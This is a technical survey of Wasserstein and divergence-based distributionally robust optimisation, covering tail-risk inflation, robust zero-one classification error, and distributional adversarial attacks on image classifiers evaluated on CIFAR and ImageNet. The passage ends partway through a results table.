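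Whether a Wasserstein ball or a divergence ball inflates tail risk more depends on the tail and on the Wasserstein order. With light tails, a polynomial divergence ball inflates risk by a constant factor, while the factor for a Wasserstein ball grows without bound further into the tail. With a power-law tail of index 3, the worst-case risk grows as the nominal risk raised to the power 3 for a Wasserstein ball of order 1, 2 for a χ² ball, and 1.5 for a Wasserstein ball of order 2. The Wasserstein ball therefore inflates risk more than the χ² ball at order 1 and less at order 2.

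### Does the worst case have a heavier tail?

Two results in this literature seem to contradict each other. In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) look for the highest probability that a loss exceeds x among all distributions in a ball. They use a Wasserstein distance of order 1 but measure the distance between losses y and z as |y^s − z^s|, so moving probability from near zero to x uses about x^s of the budget per unit of probability, as it would under order s. If the nominal distribution is a power law with an index above s, the worst-case probability approaches the budget times x^(−s) as x grows, which does not depend on the nominal tail index. Yet Deo finds that for each fixed β the worst-case distribution keeps the nominal tail index, since moving the tail by a constant does not change how fast it decays.

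Both are right because they optimise different quantities. Take the exponential losses again, with order 2 and a radius of 0.1. To make a loss above 100 as likely as possible, the adversary moves the largest losses below 100 to just above it. This raises the probability from e^(−100) to about 1.4 in a million. For a threshold of 1,000, the adversary can raise the probability from e^(−1000) to about 1 in 100 million with the same radius. Multiplying the threshold by ten therefore divides the worst-case probability by a little over a hundred, which is close to a power law with index 2, even though the nominal probability falls exponentially.

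But each threshold has its own worst-case distribution, and the one for 100 puts almost no probability near 1,000. The curve that joins these maxima is not the tail of any distribution in the ball, because a power law with index 2 has an infinite second moment, while every distribution at a finite order-2 distance from the exponential has a finite one.

The adversary who maximises CVaR at level β = 10^(−6) shifts the top millionth of losses up by 100, so that it starts at 113.8. Beyond that point the tail falls as steeply as it did before the shift, and the probability of a loss above 130 is about 10^(−13). The shifted tail therefore nearly reaches the curve of maxima near 113.8 and then falls well below it. At a smaller β, the adversary shifts a thinner slice further, so the tail nearly meets the curve at a larger loss. Worst-case CVaR therefore grows as though the tail had index p, although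 no single worst-case distribution has such a tail.

The threshold result extends beyond heavy-tailed data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) covers order-2 balls around distributions for which the probability of the event falls exponentially as the event becomes more extreme. The worst-case probability equals the nominal probability of an enlarged event, which includes every point within a certain distance of the original one. As the event becomes more extreme, the worst-case probability falls more slowly than the exponential rate.

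In stress testing, the choice of risk measure also changes the worst-case scenario. Liu and colleagues give the distribution that maximises value-at-risk, in which the adversary raises the lower part of the tail to a common value and leaves higher losses unchanged. In the order-2 example at β = 0.001, value-at-risk rises from 6.9 to 10.9, just below the worst-case CVaR of 11.1. But 98% of the tail is then at exactly 10.9, whereas the CVaR adversary would have kept the losses spread out.

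How much the worst case inflates tail risk depends on how heavy the data's own tail is. Birghila and colleagues apply their bounds to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, all above one million krone. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for excesses over a high threshold, to the top 5% and obtain a tail index of 2.03. With s = 1.5 and a radius of 3.2, the distance between the fitted and empirical distributions, their limiting formula gives a claim above 100 million krone a probability of about 0.0032, compared with 0.0009 under the fitted model. They report that the worst-case tail is only slightly more conservative than the model's 95% confidence interval, and that the result is fairly stable across values of s. An index of 1.5 is fairly close to 2.03, so the adversary can inflate the risk less than it can with exponential losses.

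### Shrinking the radius or raising the order

Deo concedes that if the radius ε shrinks fast enough as β falls, the added term stays in proportion to the nominal risk. Holding the inflation at 10% requires a radius of 0.1 × β^(1/p) × CVaR. With p = 1 and β = 0.001, this is similar for the two kinds of loss, at 0.0008 for the exponential and 0.001 for the power law. At β = 0.000001, however, the power law needs a radius nearly seven times as large as the exponential does. The modeller would therefore have to know the shape of the tail to set the radius, even though uncertainty about the tail was the reason for using a Wasserstein ball.

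A radius of 0.0008 is also much smaller than ordinary sampling error. A sample of 500 exponential losses is typically about 0.056 from the distribution that produced it in order-1 distance, some 70 times the radius. A ball that small around the sample would almost never contain the true distribution, though a ball can sometimes be useful without containing it.

Raising the order is simpler. In the exponential example it reduces the worst-case CVaR from 107.9 to 11.1, and in Deo's limit it reduces the exponent γ/p. The drawback, described in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li and Mao, 2022), is that an order-p ball around the data contains only distributions with a finite p-th moment. Any order of 2 or more therefore excludes every distribution with infinite variance, which Li and Mao call heavy-tailed, and order ∞ allows only distributions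 with bounded support.

For a power law, raising the order p reduces this inflation but eventually excludes the true distribution from the ball. The p-th moment is finite only if p is below the tail index γ, so the exponent γ/p approaches 1 as p nears the point of exclusion. With the Danish index of 2.03, a ball of order 2 can barely include the fitted tail, and a ball of order 3 excludes it at any radius. Exclusion doesn't by itself make the estimate too low, since another distribution in the ball may have a CVaR that is just as high. But it removes the usual guarantee, which requires the ball to contain the true distribution.

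Li and Mao propose distances between the extremes. Order 1 uses the average of the distances moved and order ∞ uses the largest, and they replace these with other risk measures, such as the CVaR of the distances. Suppose the new distance averages the longest tenth of the moves. The ball still contains distributions with infinite variance, and for β below 0.1 the adversary can move the tail by 0.1ε/β, a tenth of the order-1 shift. In the exponential example, this lowers the result from 107.9 to 17.9. Li and Mao say that the new distances "resolve, or at least lessen" the trade-off. For extreme tail risk they only lessen it, because the amount added to the risk still grows like 1/β.

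### Matching the tail first

Deo's own remedy drops the transport distance and starts from the criterion that, as β tends to zero, the worst-case risk should grow at the same rate as the true risk for every radius in a given range. Deo calls a family of sets weakly rate-preserving if the ratio of the logarithms of the two risks tends to 1, and strongly rate-preserving if the ratio of the risks themselves does. A Wasserstein ball of fixed radius around the true distribution is not even weakly rate-preserving when that distribution has a light tail or a tail index above p.

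The construction from n observed losses goes as follows.

1. Choose an intermediate tail level β₀ = n^(−θ), with θ between 0 and 1. With 500 losses and θ = 0.5, β₀ is about 0.045 and the tail contains 22 losses, enough to estimate its starting point.
2. Decide which kind of tail the data have. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the top losses relative to the one just below them, and the reciprocal of this average estimates γ. If the estimate is clearly below a chosen cut-off, treat the tail as a power law, and otherwise as Weibull-type.
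3. Estimate the tail's exponent, by the Hill estimate for a power law or by comparing two high quantiles for a Weibull-type tail.
4. Keep the empirical distribution up to the threshold v₀ that a fraction β₀ of the losses exceed, and replace everything beyond it with a smooth tail. For a power law, the probability of a loss above t becomes β₀(t/v₀)^(−γ).
5. Put an f-divergence ball around this spliced distribution, using a function that grows exponentially, such as f(x) = e^(x−1) − x.
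6. Draw simulated losses from the smooth tail and compute the worst-case CVaR from the dual problem, a convex minimisation over three numbers.

The fifth step uses a function that grows exponentially to exclude heavier tails. With a radius of 0.1, a χ² adversary (with f(x) = (x − 1)²/2) can make a one-in-a-million event about 450 times as likely, compared with about 12.5 times under the exponential function. The fourth step guards against the opposite error, where a tight ball around a centre with too thin a tail makes the modeller confident in a figure that is too low.

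Deo proves that the resulting sets are strongly rate-preserving for Weibull-type tails and weakly rate-preserving for power laws, even when β is smaller than 1/n and the sample contains no loss that rare. Under the weak version, the worst-case risk can still differ from the true risk by a slowly growing factor. The theory excludes some familiar distributions, such as the lognormal, which belongs to neither class.

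Some of the evidence comes from distributions whose true CVaR is known. For a radius of 0.1 and β = 0.01, these are the worst-case values as multiples of the truth:

| Centre and divergence | Power law, index 3 | Weibull-type, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spliced tail, exponential f | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Spliced tail, χ² | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Normal distribution, χ² | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The bottom row shows that a robust estimate can understate risk as well as overstate it. The ball was large but centred on the wrong distribution, and the worst case within it understated the risk by 70%.

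In simulations with samples of 500 losses from two other distributions, one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed, Deo's estimate was at least as high as the true CVaR in more than 95% of 100 repetitions at every tail level tested. The lowest estimate was 25% below the true CVaR, while the lowest from the method with a normal centre was more than 60% below. When Deo varied the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 and θ from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of estimates at least as high as the true CVaR never fell much below 90%. Deo also used the method to choose how often a trader should rebalance a portfolio that hedges an option. From 200 simulated hedging errors, Deo obtained a frequency whose true CVaR was within 10% of the best achievable.

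Only one of these experiments includes a Wasserstein ball. Deo replaced about a tenth of the losses from a heavy-tailed distribution with lognormal ones and compared the rate-preserving set with an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 around the sample. The Wasserstein estimates were lower, contrary to what the inflation theorems would suggest, and they covered the true CVaR in only 60–70% of repetitions, compared with 87–93% for the rate-preserving set. The theorems concern a ball around a distribution that already has the right tail. Here the ball is centred on a sample of 500 observations, which understates the tail, and at moderate β adding 0.05/β may not make up for it.

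Deo again compares the estimate with the χ² estimate on real data. For the Danish fire claims, Deo took 30 overlapping windows of 200 claims and used the CVaR of the full data set as the benchmark. At β = 0.03, the estimate was below the χ² estimate and at or above the benchmark in 26 of the windows. For equities, Deo used 5,982 days of returns on 48 industry portfolios from the Fama–French database, from July 2004 to December 2024, to estimate the losses of an agent who insures firms that hold these portfolios. The estimate was at or above the benchmark in 27 of 30 windows of 150 days, and in those 27 it was 30–50% less conservative than the χ² estimate.

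These tests are easier than the problem the theory addresses. At β = 0.03, a window of 200 claims contains six tail losses, so the method hardly has to extrapolate. Testing it at levels where a window contains no tail losses would require a benchmark from a much longer record, because even the full Danish data set has only about two claims in its top thousandth.

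## Why examples near the decision boundary are moved first

Under the insurer's loss and CVaR, the adversary gains by making bad outcomes worse. But the zero-one loss counts every mistake equally, however far the example lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the adversary can raise it only by turning correct classifications into errors. The adversary therefore starts with the correctly classified examples nearest the boundary, which need to move the least.

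The cost depends on the example's distance to misclassification, or margin: the length d_i of the shortest move that makes the classifier wrong about example i, with its label held fixed. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that for finite data and order 1, the robust classification error is the solution of a fractional knapsack problem. At any finite order p, the problem reads

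$$\max_{v}\;\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^N d_i^{\,p}\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p,\qquad 0\le v_i\le\tfrac1N$$

where v_i is the part of example i's probability that ends up misclassified. Existing errors have d_i = 0 and cost nothing. The adversary then takes the correct examples in order of distance, moves each to the boundary, and splits the one on which the budget runs out.

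Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, write out the resulting worst-case distribution, which they credit to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt. Their version covers any system that fails when a random quantity lands in an "unsafe" set. They include the boundary in this set, so for a classifier a tie counts as an error. The adversary can therefore stop exactly on the boundary, and a worst-case distribution always exists, even at order 1 on an unbounded domain.

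### Ten examples

Suppose a classifier correctly labels ten examples, each with probability mass 0.1, and their distances to the decision boundary are 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. The Wasserstein radius is 0.06, so the transport budget is 0.06 at order 1 and 0.06² = 0.0036 at order 2.

| Distance | Cost, order 1 | Running total | Cost, order 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
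| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.030 |

The order-1 adversary can cause exactly three errors, for a robust error of 30%. At order 2, moving the nearest example across the boundary uses 0.001 of the budget and leaves 0.0026, which is enough to move 65% of the next example's mass. The robust error is then 10% + 6.5% = 16.5%. An attack that may move each example by at most 0.06 causes no errors, because the nearest example is 0.1 from the boundary.

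Pooling the budget has a similar effect on a real network. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, tested a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It classified 84.6% of the unaltered images correctly. With a radius of 8/255, measured by the largest change to any pixel value, the strongest attack they tried at each order reduced accuracy to 55.5% at order ∞, 25.2% at order 2 and 12.9% at order 1. (The next section describes the attacks, which can underestimate the robust error but not overstate it.)

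The order-1 attack caused errors on about 72% of the images without enormous changes. Its budget averaged 8/255 per image, so the images it moved changed by at most about 11/255 on average. Many images lay well within 8/255 of an error, and the attack used their leftover budget on images slightly beyond that distance.

### The lower tail of the margins

In the ten-example calculation, the seven largest margins could have been ten times larger without changing the order-1 result. Ho-Nguyen and Wright make this precise with CVaR, applied to the smallest margins instead of the largest losses. At order 1, the robust error is at most ρ exactly when

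$$\rho\times(\text{average margin of the nearest fraction }\rho)\;\ge\;\varepsilon$$

For the ten examples and ρ = 0.3, the nearest margins average 0.2, and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is the radius. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) gives essentially the same test for a decision that must stay safe with a chosen probability. The smallest distances to the unsafe set are added up and divided by N, and the result is compared with the radius.

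How much of the lower tail matters depends on the radius. Suppose a rival classifier also gets all ten examples right, but with a margin of 0.25 on each. These are the robust errors at order 1:

| Radius | Margins from 0.1 to 1.0 | All margins 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.06 | 30% | 24% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 58% | 80% |

The rival classifier does better at small radii because it has no examples very close to its decision boundary, and worse at large radii because it has none far away. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the best robust classifier at a given radius is the one with the largest average margin over the fraction ρ of examples nearest its boundary, where ρ is the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve at that radius. Once the modeller chooses the radius, the data determine how many examples are included in this average.

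At a small enough radius, the worst case moves only the correctly classified example nearest the decision boundary. Robust training then picks, from the classifiers with the fewest errors on the data, one with the largest margin on the examples it classifies correctly. This extends the classical maximum-margin classifier to data that no classifier can separate perfectly. Training with a separate limit on how far each example can move gives a weaker guarantee. All classifiers that separate the data with margins above the limit have zero training error, and the objective does not favour the one with the largest margin.

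But the radius has to be very small. For separable data with N equally weighted examples, it must be below the largest achievable margin divided by N. With 10,000 examples and a largest margin of 0.1, that limit is 0.00001.

Margins do not affect the worst case over an f-divergence ball. The adversary can only reweight examples, and their losses depend only on whether they are classified correctly, so the worst case depends only on the ordinary error rate. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite a proof by Hu and colleagues that this kind of robust training returns the same classifiers as ordinary training on the zero-one loss.

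### Why the density near the boundary matters

With many examples, it is easier to work with a density than to sort distances. Let g be the density of correctly classified examples at the boundary, so that a fraction of about gs lies within a small distance s of an error. At order 1, the adversary moves all of these up to some cut-off s. They travel s/2 on average, at a total cost of gs²/2. Setting this equal to ε gives

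$$s=\sqrt{2\varepsilon/g},\qquad \text{added error}=gs=\sqrt{2g\varepsilon}$$

The same calculation at order p gives an added error of (p + 1)^{1/(p+1)} (gε)^{p/(p+1)}, which tends to gε as p tends to infinity. For a density of 1:

| Radius | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14% | 6.7% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 1.4% | 0.31% | 0.01% |

At order 1, dividing the radius by 100 divides the added error by only 10. The order-1 adversary causes about 14 times as many errors as the pointwise one at the larger radius, and about 140 times as many at the smaller radius. Shrinking the ball therefore reduces pessimism about the error rate only slowly. If the loss is instead smooth with bounded slope, the added loss shrinks at least in proportion to the radius.

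An error rate estimated from N examples has a sampling error of order 1/√N. A radius of order 1/N in the type-1 Wasserstein distance is enough to raise the worst-case error rate by that much. If the worst-case loss grew in proportion to the radius, the radius would have to be of order 1/√N to have the same effect.

The density of examples near the decision boundary also acts as a penalty in training. Yang and Gao (2022), whose work Le and colleagues summarise, relate the regularising effect of robust training with the zero-one loss to this density and to the radius. If two classifiers have the same error rate, the one whose boundary passes through a less dense region has the lower robust error at a small radius. Doubling the density raises the added error by about 41% at order 1 and doubles it at order ∞.

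### Training with the ramp loss

For linear classifiers, the dual turns robust training into a regularised problem. Label the classes +1 and −1, and let the score of an example be r = y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. With order 1, infinite label cost and no limits on the inputs, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that minimising the robust error is equivalent to solving

$$\min_{w,b}\;\varepsilon\|w\|_*+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_R\big(y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big),\qquad L_R(r)=\min\{1,\max\{0,1-r\}\}$$

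Here ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of the weights, which is their Euclidean norm if the ground distance is Euclidean. L_R is the ramp loss, which is 1 for any error, 0 for scores of 1 or more, and linear in between.

The ramp comes from the penalty λ on transport. Turning example i into an error yields a net gain of 1 − λd_i, so the dual objective is λε plus the average of max(0, 1 − λd_i). For a linear classifier, the margin d_i is the example's score divided by ‖w‖_*, or zero if the score is negative. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the modeller can scale them until ‖w‖_* equals λ. Then λd_i is the score, or zero for an error, and each term in the average is a ramp that equals 1 for errors and falls linearly to 0 as the score rises from 0 to 1. At the optimum, ‖w‖_* is the Lagrange multiplier for the transport budget ε. The adversary moves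 the correctly classified examples with scores below 1, and may also move some with a score of exactly 1.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − r), equals the ramp loss for correctly classified examples but keeps rising as errors get worse. An example with a score of −9 has a hinge loss of 10 and a ramp loss of 1. Under the hinge loss, this example contributes a gradient proportional to the size of its input. Under the ramp loss, it contributes none, because moving the boundary slightly doesn't change its loss. Only examples with scores between 0 and 1 contribute to the gradient of the ramp loss. Training with the ramp loss therefore stops correcting examples that are badly misclassified, which helps if their labels are mistaken and hurts if they belong to a small group that the classifier serves poorly.

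Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested the helpful case on simulated data with ten inputs and 10,000 training examples, drawn from three distributions. They flipped the labels of about 5%, 10% or 15% of the examples, all from one class, and moved those examples further from the true boundary. On clean test data, the hinge-loss classifier's error rose steeply as the corruption increased, while the ramp-loss classifier's error was much more stable. For every fraction ρ they plotted, the ramp-loss classifier's average margin over the nearest ρ of examples was at least as large as the hinge-loss classifier's.

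This design suits the ramp loss because it puts the corrupted examples where that loss is flat. The protection against wrong labels comes from the bounded loss rather than the Wasserstein ball, since an infinite label cost keeps flipped labels out of the ball.

A bounded loss makes the training problem non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. Exact solvers exist but scale badly with the number of examples. Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smoothed the ramp, squared the penalty on the weights and ran a standard descent method from 20 random starting points. With 800 to 1,600 examples in 5 dimensions, or 6,400 to 12,800 in 40 dimensions, every start led to the same classifier. They prove that no false solutions exist if the inputs have a spherically symmetric distribution and a hyperplane through its centre separates the classes perfectly, but few real data sets meet those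 conditions.

*Distributionally Robust Universal Classification* (2025) trains a robust classifier on the zero-one loss without requiring it to be linear. It optimises the labels assigned to the observed inputs, then gives any new input the label of its nearest observed neighbour. The number of decision variables grows linearly with the sample size and doesn't depend on the number of features. As the sample grows, the optimal value approaches that of the robust problem over all classifiers.

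### Which real shifts single out these examples

In the ten-example calculation, the order-1 adversary with a radius of 0.06 flips the examples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the same three that a pointwise attack with a limit of 0.3 would flip. In general, for the zero-one loss, the shared budget has the same effect as a separate limit on each example, apart from ties and the example that splits, but this limit is larger than the radius and depends on the data. A modeller can therefore compute the limit and ask whether a single input could plausibly change that much. Here, a robust error of 30% is a sensible warning if inputs could plausibly change by 0.3, but it is too pessimistic if they never change by more than 0.06.

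In some shifts, distance to the boundary does determine which examples move. Suppose a lender rejects applicants whose score is below a threshold, and applicants can raise their score at a cost proportional to the change. If approval is worth the same to everyone, only the rejected applicants within some distance of the threshold will raise their scores enough to cross it. Among applicants who would default, this is the same shift that the order-1 adversary makes. It requires no coordination, because each applicant responds separately to the same cost per point.

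A drifting sensor, by contrast, shifts every input by the same amount in the same direction. A drift of 0.06 uses the adversary's whole order-1 budget but flips none of the ten examples. Even if the drift moved all ten towards the boundary, it would have to be 0.3, five times the budget, to flip three. For this kind of shift, the pooled budget lets the adversary cause errors that the sensor could not produce.

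How realistic the worst case is depends on where the examples land as well as how far they move. If the classes overlap, the moved examples land among real inputs that look much like them. If a wide gap separates the classes, a good classifier puts its boundary inside the gap, so the adversary moves probability into a region with no data, and the wider the gap, the less the worst-case distribution resembles the training data. A high density of data near the boundary therefore makes the worst case more believable, even though it also makes robust error rise quickly.

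## Attacks that search for a worst-case distribution

To solve the knapsack problem for the zero-one loss, the adversary needs each example's distance to misclassification. For a linear classifier, this is the score divided by a norm of the weights. No such formula exists for a neural network. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures, is a point in 3,072 dimensions, and misclassified inputs can lie in many directions from it. A gradient-based search may find one of these inputs without finding the nearest.

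Such a search still gives a bound, because any misclassified input it finds is at least as far away as the nearest one. A distributional attack uses these inputs to build a distribution inside the ball, so the resulting error rate can't exceed the robust classification error. A high error rate therefore proves that the network is vulnerable, but a weak attack can produce a low error rate even on a vulnerable network.

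### Gradient attacks with a shared budget

Before 2023, according to Bai and colleagues, even papers that trained networks against distributional threats tested them with pointwise attacks. Their own attack starts from the small-radius approximation, in which example i moves a distance proportional to g_i^{1/(p−1)}, where g_i is the length of the loss gradient. It applies this rule repeatedly in small steps:

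$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\Big[x_i+\alpha\, h_i\,\big(g_i/\Upsilon\big)^{1/(p-1)}\Big]$$

Here α is the step size, h_i is the unit vector along which the loss rises fastest, and Υ is an average of the gradient lengths over the test set (their root mean square when p = 2). At order ∞ the exponent is zero, so every image moves the same distance and the rule becomes projected gradient descent, the standard pointwise attack.

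The projection keeps the attack within budget by shrinking every displacement by the same factor when their order-p average is too large. Bai and colleagues measure the distance by matching each image with its own altered copy. An exact calculation of the Wasserstein distance would also consider matching an image with another's copy, but that is slow. Their shortcut never understates the distance, so the attack stays inside the ball.

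The choice of loss mattered a great deal. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The table shows average accuracy for networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong pointwise attacks, and DLR is a loss from AutoAttack based on differences between the network's scores.

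| Attack | Radius 8/255, largest pixel change | Radius 1/2, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Order 2, DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Order 2, rectified DLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

The order-2 ball contains the order-∞ ball, so the true robust accuracy at order 2 can't be higher than at order ∞. The figures of 61.3% and 79.0% therefore reflect failed attacks.

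This happens because these losses keep growing after an image is misclassified. Suppose a linear classifier's score equals the signed distance to its boundary, and the data are two examples, one correct with a score of 0.5 and one wrong with a score of −3. At order 1 and a radius of 0.25, the adversary can move one example by 0.5. Moving the correct example to the boundary raises the error rate from 50% to 100% but adds only 0.22 to its cross-entropy. An attack on cross-entropy will instead move the wrong example 0.5 further, which adds 0.48 and creates no new error. At order 2, with a radius just large enough to move one example by 0.5, the attack moves both examples, and the correct one moves by about 0.2, too little to cause an error.

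With Bai and colleagues' rectified loss, an attack gains nothing by moving an image further once it is misclassified, because the loss is then zero and its gradient vanishes. For a correctly classified image, the loss is the negative of the correct label's lead over the runner-up, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

With this loss, networks with similar accuracy under pointwise attacks can differ under the order-2 attack. Two large RobustBench networks keep 66.6% and 66.1% accuracy against pointwise attacks at 8/255, but 48.0% and 59.3% against the order-2 attack. The first network probably has more images that can be misclassified with a perturbation just larger than 8/255, although the order-2 attack may also be less effective on the second.

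These attacks took between 1 and 12 hours per network on one GPU. Bai and colleagues also give a much faster way to estimate a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If misclassified images have an average loss of W and correctly classified ones an average loss of C, an attack that raises the overall average loss by Δ can cause new errors on at most a fraction of about Δ/(W − C) of the images. Approximating Δ by ε times Υ, they computed bounds for 100 images in 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack.

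But turning a barely correct image into a barely wrong one adds almost no loss, so the argument relies on the assumption that small attacks rarely succeed. At a pointwise radius of 8/255, the supposed lower bound on accuracy exceeded some networks' accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which underestimates the loss at that radius.

### Partial Sinkhorn

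*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) adds a penalty to reduce the same waste of budget. Its adversary has a shared order-1 budget and moves each example whole. The paper describes the change to each image as a transport plan between pixels, where P_i(j, k) is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel j to pixel k in image i. If every image has a total brightness of 1 and moving one unit to a different pixel has a transport cost of 2, the minimum transport cost equals the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The transport plan is therefore equivalent to measuring pixel changes directly, but it makes it possible to add an entropy term, λ times the sum of P log P, which discourages extreme changes.

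The entropy term also makes the problem quick to solve with a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a transport plan until their sums match the source and target distributions.

1. Replace the loss by its tangent at the current altered images.
2. Find the best plans for this simpler problem, rescaling the rows to match the original images. The columns have no fixed target, because they make up the altered image that the attack is still choosing. This is why the method is called partial.
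3. Read the new images off the columns and start again, until the loss stops improving.

The routine adapts one from *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). That paper's attack differs from the ones in this section because its Wasserstein distance measures how far brightness moves between the pixels of a single image, and each image has its own budget.

On 1,000 artificial points in two dimensions, the attack without the penalty pushed misclassified points to the edge of the allowed region. With the penalty, points near the decision boundary moved just across it. The entropy term does not account for which points are already misclassified, so it reduces the wasted movement of misclassified points only indirectly, by discouraging large moves.

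Bertolace and colleagues also attacked linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and 3s from 8s. For the same average absolute change per image, their method lowered accuracy more than the fast gradient sign method, a one-step pointwise attack, and its advantage was clearest when the changes were small. Their method averaged 7 outer and 56 inner iterations, and with batches of 64 images an inner loop took about 0.4 seconds on one processor core.

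This is a weak test. The fast gradient sign method changes almost every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient when attacks are compared by total change, so some of the advantage may not come from sharing a budget. Bertolace and colleagues did not compare their method with multi-step attacks or with the knapsack solution, which is easy to compute for a linear classifier. Their convergence proof also requires a loss that is convex in the input, which is generally not true of neural networks.

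### Finding destinations, then allocating probability

Both attacks use a single search to choose where to move each example and how to allocate the budget. Flow-based generators, which learn to produce worst-case samples, do the same. Le and colleagues separate the two tasks.

Their search for destinations handles one correctly classified image at a time:

1. Take the rival labels with the highest scores: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ten for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).
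2. For each rival, move the image in steps of ε/4, each in the direction that most raises the rival's score relative to the correct label's. Stop at the first error, or after 16 steps.
3. If there is an error, bisect between the last correct point and the first wrong one. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat eight times.
4. Keep the closest wrong point over all the rivals.

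Sixteen steps can take an image up to 4ε away. The search looks beyond ε because the budget is shared.

The attack then decides how much of each example's probability goes to each candidate. Let Z_i be the candidates for example i, including its original position, and let w_i(z) be the probability sent to z. The allocation solves a linear program:

$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{z\in Z_i} w_i(z)\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z\in Z_i}w_i(z)=\tfrac1N,\quad \sum_i\sum_{z\in Z_i} d(z_i,z)^p\,w_i(z)\le\varepsilon^p$$

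With the zero-one loss, this is the knapsack problem again, but with the distances the search found instead of the true ones. Other attacks can also supply the candidates. Le and colleagues run each of these attacks at budgets ε and 4ε, then bisect between the original image and any misclassified image it returns.

An example shows what the second stage gains. Suppose four images are at distances 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 from an error, the order is 2 and the radius is 0.2, so the squared distances the images move can add up to at most 0.16. An attack that moves every image by 0.2 uses all of this and causes two errors, an error rate of 50%. It moves the two near images twice as far as necessary and the other two not far enough to cause an error. Stopping the near images at the boundary uses only 0.01 each, and moving the third image to its error uses 0.09. This raises the error rate to 75% and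 leaves 0.05. The fourth image needs 0.25, so an attack that moves only whole images stays at 75%. An attack that can split the image moves 20% of its probability to the error and reaches 80%.

Splitting an example never weakens the attack, since the attack can still move the example whole. But some optimal solution splits at most one example, so with 10,000 images splitting adds at most 0.01 percentage points. Almost all of the gain on real data comes from leaving unpromising images in place and moving the others no further than necessary. Bisection alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2 across the four other attacks and three data sets that Le and colleagues tested.

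The allocation is exact for the candidates it receives, so any gap between the attack's loss and the worst-case loss comes from the search. The attack moves an image farther than necessary if the search misses the nearest error, and leaves the image unchanged if the search finds none. The attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with no guarantee of how close the bound is.

### Results on 18 networks

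Le and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, with a radius of 8/255 for the two CIFAR data sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. They used all 10,000 test images from each CIFAR set and 5,000 validation images from ImageNet, and ran everything on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The table gives the accuracy after optimal allocation, averaged over the networks for each data set, and the average runtime in minutes. Auto-PGD is a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, and the minimum-margin attack directly reduces the correct label's lead.

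| Data set (networks) | Order | Nearby-error search | Minimum-margin | Wasserstein gradient | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 1 | 18.0% (21) | 22.4% (25) | 21.7% (49) | 25.2% (56) | 28.7% (57) |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2 | 29.5% (21) | 36.9% (25) | 33.6% (49) | 40.4% (56) | 43.4% (57) |
| CIFAR-100 (4) | 1 | 2.8% (22) | 2.4% (19) | 3.9% (44) | 6.2% (45) | 8.5% (45) |
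| CIFAR-100 (4) | 2 | 9.1% (22) | 13.5% (19) | 14.2% (44) | 20.6% (45) | 23.1% (45) |
| ImageNet (4) | 1 | 8.8% (48) | 11.4% (19) | 13.5% (73) | 13.5% (35) | 15.7% (36) |
| ImageNet (4) | 2 | 17.7% (48) | 24.5% (19) | 25.1% (73) | 28.3% (35) | 30.7% (36) |

At order 2, the nearby-error search produced the lowest average accuracy on every data set. The CIFAR-10 averages include one network that was not adversarially trained, which has 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under every attack in the table.

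The next table separates the contribution of allocation from that of the search for individual networks. The direct attack is Bai and colleagues' gradient attack, with each image moved whole to the point the attack returned. All the attacks have order 2, and runtimes are in minutes. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width.

| Network | Unaltered images | Direct gradient attack | Gradient attack, reallocated | Nearby-error search |
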